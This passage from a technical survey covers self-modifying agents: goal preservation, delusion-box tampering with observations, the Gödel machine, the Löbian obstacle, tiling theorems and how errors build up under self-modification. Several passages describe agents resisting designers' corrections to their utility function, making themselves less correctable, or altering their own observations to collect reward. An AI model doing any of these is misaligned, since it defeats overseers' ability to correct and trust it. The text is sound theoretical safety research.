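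Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to change itself for no gain. But the assumption also protects an ignorant agent. In the example above, the ignorant agent values all three versions at 1.6, so under Hibbard's rule it would not change itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result holds for ignorant agents too. Their own theorem lets the agent break ties in any way, so it rules out harmful changes that Hibbard's rule avoids only by fixing how ties are broken.

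Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve its beliefs despite this result. To evaluate a more accurate way of predicting, it has to look back at its record of observations, as it already does when it conditionalises, because it can't make that evaluation by looking ahead with its current way of predicting.

Designers may not want an agent that preserves its goals. If they give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since random exploration usually lowers expected utility. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises the related worry that an agent able to change how it learns can keep up its short-term performance while making itself less responsive to later correction.

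### When the environment can reach the agent

The theorem also allows a realistic agent to tamper with its evidence. The chess player wouldn't change its utility function, but it might change the program that reports who won. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied such tampering in 2011 with a *delusion box*, which an agent can use to alter its own observations. In Hibbard's account of their argument, an agent that maximises observed reward will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose the agent can earn 0.8 per step without the box, the box would show it a reward of 1 per step, and *P* is its credence that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step and not using it is worth at most 0.8*P* + (1 − *P*), so the agent prefers the box whenever *P* is above five sixths.

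Orseau and Ring reach the same conclusion for agents that pursue a goal defined by their observations and for agents that try to predict their observations. Agents that seek knowledge don't consistently choose the box. Hibbard proposes defining an agent's utility in terms of its learned model of the environment instead of its observations. In one of his examples, an agent scores a point whenever its action matches a variable that it can predict by watching. It scores 87.5% of the time if it watches and 50% if it uses the box, so it keeps watching.

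The delusion box changes what the agent sees but not its program. Orseau and Ring also considered agents whose code the environment can modify. Hibbard's result and the later theorem both assume that it can't. If it can, an agent can't stay the same simply by choosing to. Suppose that in the two-press example, a fault replaces the unchanged program with the damaged one a quarter of the time. Choosing to stay the same is then worth 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.4, and the agent would do better to install a program that behaves identically but resists the fault.

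Even a perfect reasoner may have grounds to change how it decides if the environment can read its code. If a causal decision theorist expects Newcomb's demon to scan her brain tonight, her own theory recommends that she rewire herself now, if she can, to take only the blue box tomorrow. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) regard a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one.

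### Knowing what a new program will do

The realistic agent's formula contains the value of the new policy, *V*^π′. To calculate it, the agent must know what the new policy would do after every history that might follow. If the policies are computer programs, the agent must know their outputs without running them, so although it can modify its own program, it is still logically omniscient about every program it could become. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the agent knows the self-modifying consequences of its actions, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

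The two-press machine might also offer a fourth version of the agent, which will win 1 on the second press if the quintillionth digit of π is even and nothing if it is odd. A logically omniscient agent knows whether this version is worth 1.8 or 0.8. The ordinary player has a credence of 0.5 that the digit is even, so she values the version at 1.3 and stays as she is, which means she misses an improvement if the digit is even.

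Suppose she runs a quick program that is right 90% of the time, and it prints "even". The new version then has an expected value of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 for her, so she installs it, and one time in ten she ends up with 0.8. She made the best choice given her credences, but the theorem's guarantee that every modification is harmless no longer holds.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, avoids such gambles by requiring proof. It searches for proofs about its own code and may rewrite any part of that code, including the proof searcher and the utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise expected utility under its present utility function. The machine therefore evaluates modifications in the realistic way, without knowing in advance what every possible program would do.

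In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that a machine that changes its program only when it can prove the new one is better will miss infinitely many real improvements. They use a simple score, which is 1 for a program that eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 for any other program. To show that a new program is better, the machine has to prove that the old one scores 0, which may require proving that it runs forever. A computer can list every improvement that a given set of axioms can prove, but not every true improvement, so some true improvements can't be proved from those axioms.

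No other test that always gives an answer can be perfect either. As with the two-button machine that ran its player's program, someone could write a program that runs the test on itself, then does badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it.

Moser and colleagues show that tossing coins doesn't help. If a coin-tossing test were wrong at most a third of the time on every program, a computer could follow every sequence of coin tosses and take the more probable answer, which would always be right. Asking for just one improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because someone can design the list to defeat the search.

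An agent also can't become logically omniscient by rewriting itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) considers a program that can revise itself any number of times, including the part that makes the revisions. One fixed program could simulate the whole process, so if no program can answer every question of a certain kind, no series of computable revisions will produce one that can. Revision can still make an agent much faster, for instance by having it store answers it would otherwise have to work out again.

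### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty for agents that rely on proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is good. It is deciding whether to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, but has a faster computer.

The agent would happily accept any particular proof that the successor showed it. But it has to decide before the successor has found any proofs, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. For each action *b*, it has to prove:

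> If there is a proof that *b* is good, then *b* is good.

The successor uses the agent's own axioms, so "proof" here means a proof in the agent's own theory. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove "if there is a proof that this action is good, then it is good" only for actions that it can already prove to be good. If it could prove this for every action, it could also prove that every action was good, including the disastrous ones. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it uses before the modification.

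An agent can sometimes approve a successor with weaker axioms. For example, an agent that assumes Peano arithmetic, and also assumes that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, can trust a successor that uses Peano arithmetic alone. But that successor can't trust another agent with the same axioms. If every agent has to be weaker than the one before, the agents soon become too weak to be useful.

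A logically omniscient agent wouldn't need the general assurance about its successor, because it would know what the successor would do in each situation and could judge those actions directly. The obstacle arises for an agent that has to trust reasoning it hasn't carried out, as anyone who builds something cleverer than themselves usually has to.

### Ways round the obstacle

One simple precaution is to stop the agent from rewriting the part of its code that does the reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions this kind of restriction, which also prevents the agent from improving its reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and the strength of the agents' axioms never falls below a level fixed at the start.

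*Working through a small tiling result*, a forum post, suggests that the obstacle arises from requiring a proof of fixed length to guarantee all future proofs, however long. It proposes handling each successor as it arises. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two logics that avoid the obstacle by weakening the agent's principles about knowledge and belief, while keeping what it regards as a defensible account of human-like knowledge. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) drops the requirement of proof and requires only that an agent approximately trust its successor over a limited period.

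Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle entirely. A logical inductor already trusts its later prices more than its current ones. Demski and colleagues build on Armstrong's observation. They say a set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. The term comes from an analogy with a pattern that repeats across a floor.

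Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns a version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that the environment is *fair*, meaning that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour but has the later behaviour built in from the start. The two policies have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In Newcomb's problem, for example, this agent already plans to take one box, so it would gain nothing by rewiring itself to do so.

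Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because a single calculation settles everything in advance and the agent never has to trust a later self. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had argued that a good theory should let an agent trust a successor whose choices it can't predict. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices.

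Suppose such an agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, and can't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it is 90% confident that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red now has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green has an expected value of $1. It may therefore press red twice when it would have done better to settle on green for both, so it has a good reason to rewrite itself.

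The theorem for this kind of agent assumes that no such traps exist. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then offer more limited assumptions, under which the agent reasons about how its other choices are made.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* argues that the resulting theorem still requires logical omniscience, because the agent has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. The paper instead lets the agent estimate this value with some error, and shows that the error carries through to the conclusion without growing. If the estimate is off by at most 0.01, and the other steps hold exactly, the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than 0.01. The paper also proves that, under further conditions, the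 average error tends to zero for an agent that learns from repeated decisions.

This is progress on the assumption of omniscience, but a long-run average is weak protection against self-modification. An agent could make one ruinous change to itself early and be unable to learn from it, because the program that did the learning would be gone.

### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to Everitt and colleagues' theorem if the agent is only nearly perfect. Their agent chooses a policy whose expected discounted utility is within some small amount ε of the best possible. If it can modify itself, its expected loss from step *t* onwards may be as large as

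$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

In the proof, a loss of δ at step *t* counts as a loss of only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent's total loss, measured from the start, is at most ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). It also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the most utility the agent could lose.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, so an agent's discounted future value is never more than 10. If the agent can modify itself, its possible loss is 0.01 from step 1 onward, about 0.1 from step 23, about 1 from step 45 and the full 10 from step 67. It could lose the full 10 by turning itself into a series of versions that press the right button for 66 steps and the wrong one forever after. Discounted to the first step, this plan loses 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent may accept it. An agent that can't modify itself and stays within 0.01 of the best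 in every situation can lose at most 0.01 from any step onward.

A loss has little effect on expected value if it is improbable, just as it does if it is far in the future. The agent might install a successor that does everything wrong after an observation with a probability of one in a thousand. Even if this results in a loss of 9, the expected value falls by only 0.009.

If the agent's designers care as little about the distant future as its discount factor implies, they have no reason to complain, because the discounted loss never exceeds ε. The problem arises when they introduced discounting for convenience, for example because planning far ahead takes too much computation, but still care about how the agent behaves later. Tětek and colleagues also stress that this is a worst case, and that an agent with small errors need not deteriorate so badly.

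Mistaken knowledge doesn't have this effect. Suppose an agent always finds the best policy according to its own beliefs and utility function, but the utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step. With the same discount factor, it may lose up to 0.2, and this limit is the same at step 67 as at step 1. If its probabilities are off by 0.01 instead, the limit is about 1.65 and is also constant. Such an agent never installs a successor that it judges to be worse, so self-modification can't add to its original mistake. A logically omniscient agent can therefore be wrong about the world and still modify itself without deteriorating. The danger comes from failing to work out which option is best, and every real agent is liable to fail in this way.

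Losses can also build up through imperfect testing. Moser and colleagues show that a reliable test is possible if it measures only what a program does within a fixed time. A program can't defeat this test by running it on itself, because the test takes longer than the time allowed. But the test is reliable only for performance within that time. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to pass any of them, and each update makes it solve one task quickly and give up on another. The test approves every update, and after five of them the program's score has risen from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

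Some recent coding agents edit their own code in this way and use scores on programming benchmarks to choose which versions to develop further. Wang, Piękos and colleagues find in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's score predicts only imperfectly how much further it can improve itself.

Like Everitt and colleagues, Tětek and colleagues represent self-modification as a special kind of action available to an agent that is otherwise separate from its environment. They note that it isn't clear what would count as self-modification for an embedded agent, since there is no sharp boundary between the agent and its environment. Emmy modifies herself if she replaces one of her circuits. She also changes her future behaviour if she writes a note that will change her mind tomorrow, or persuades the engineer who maintains her to install different software, but in these cases she does it by acting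 on the world.
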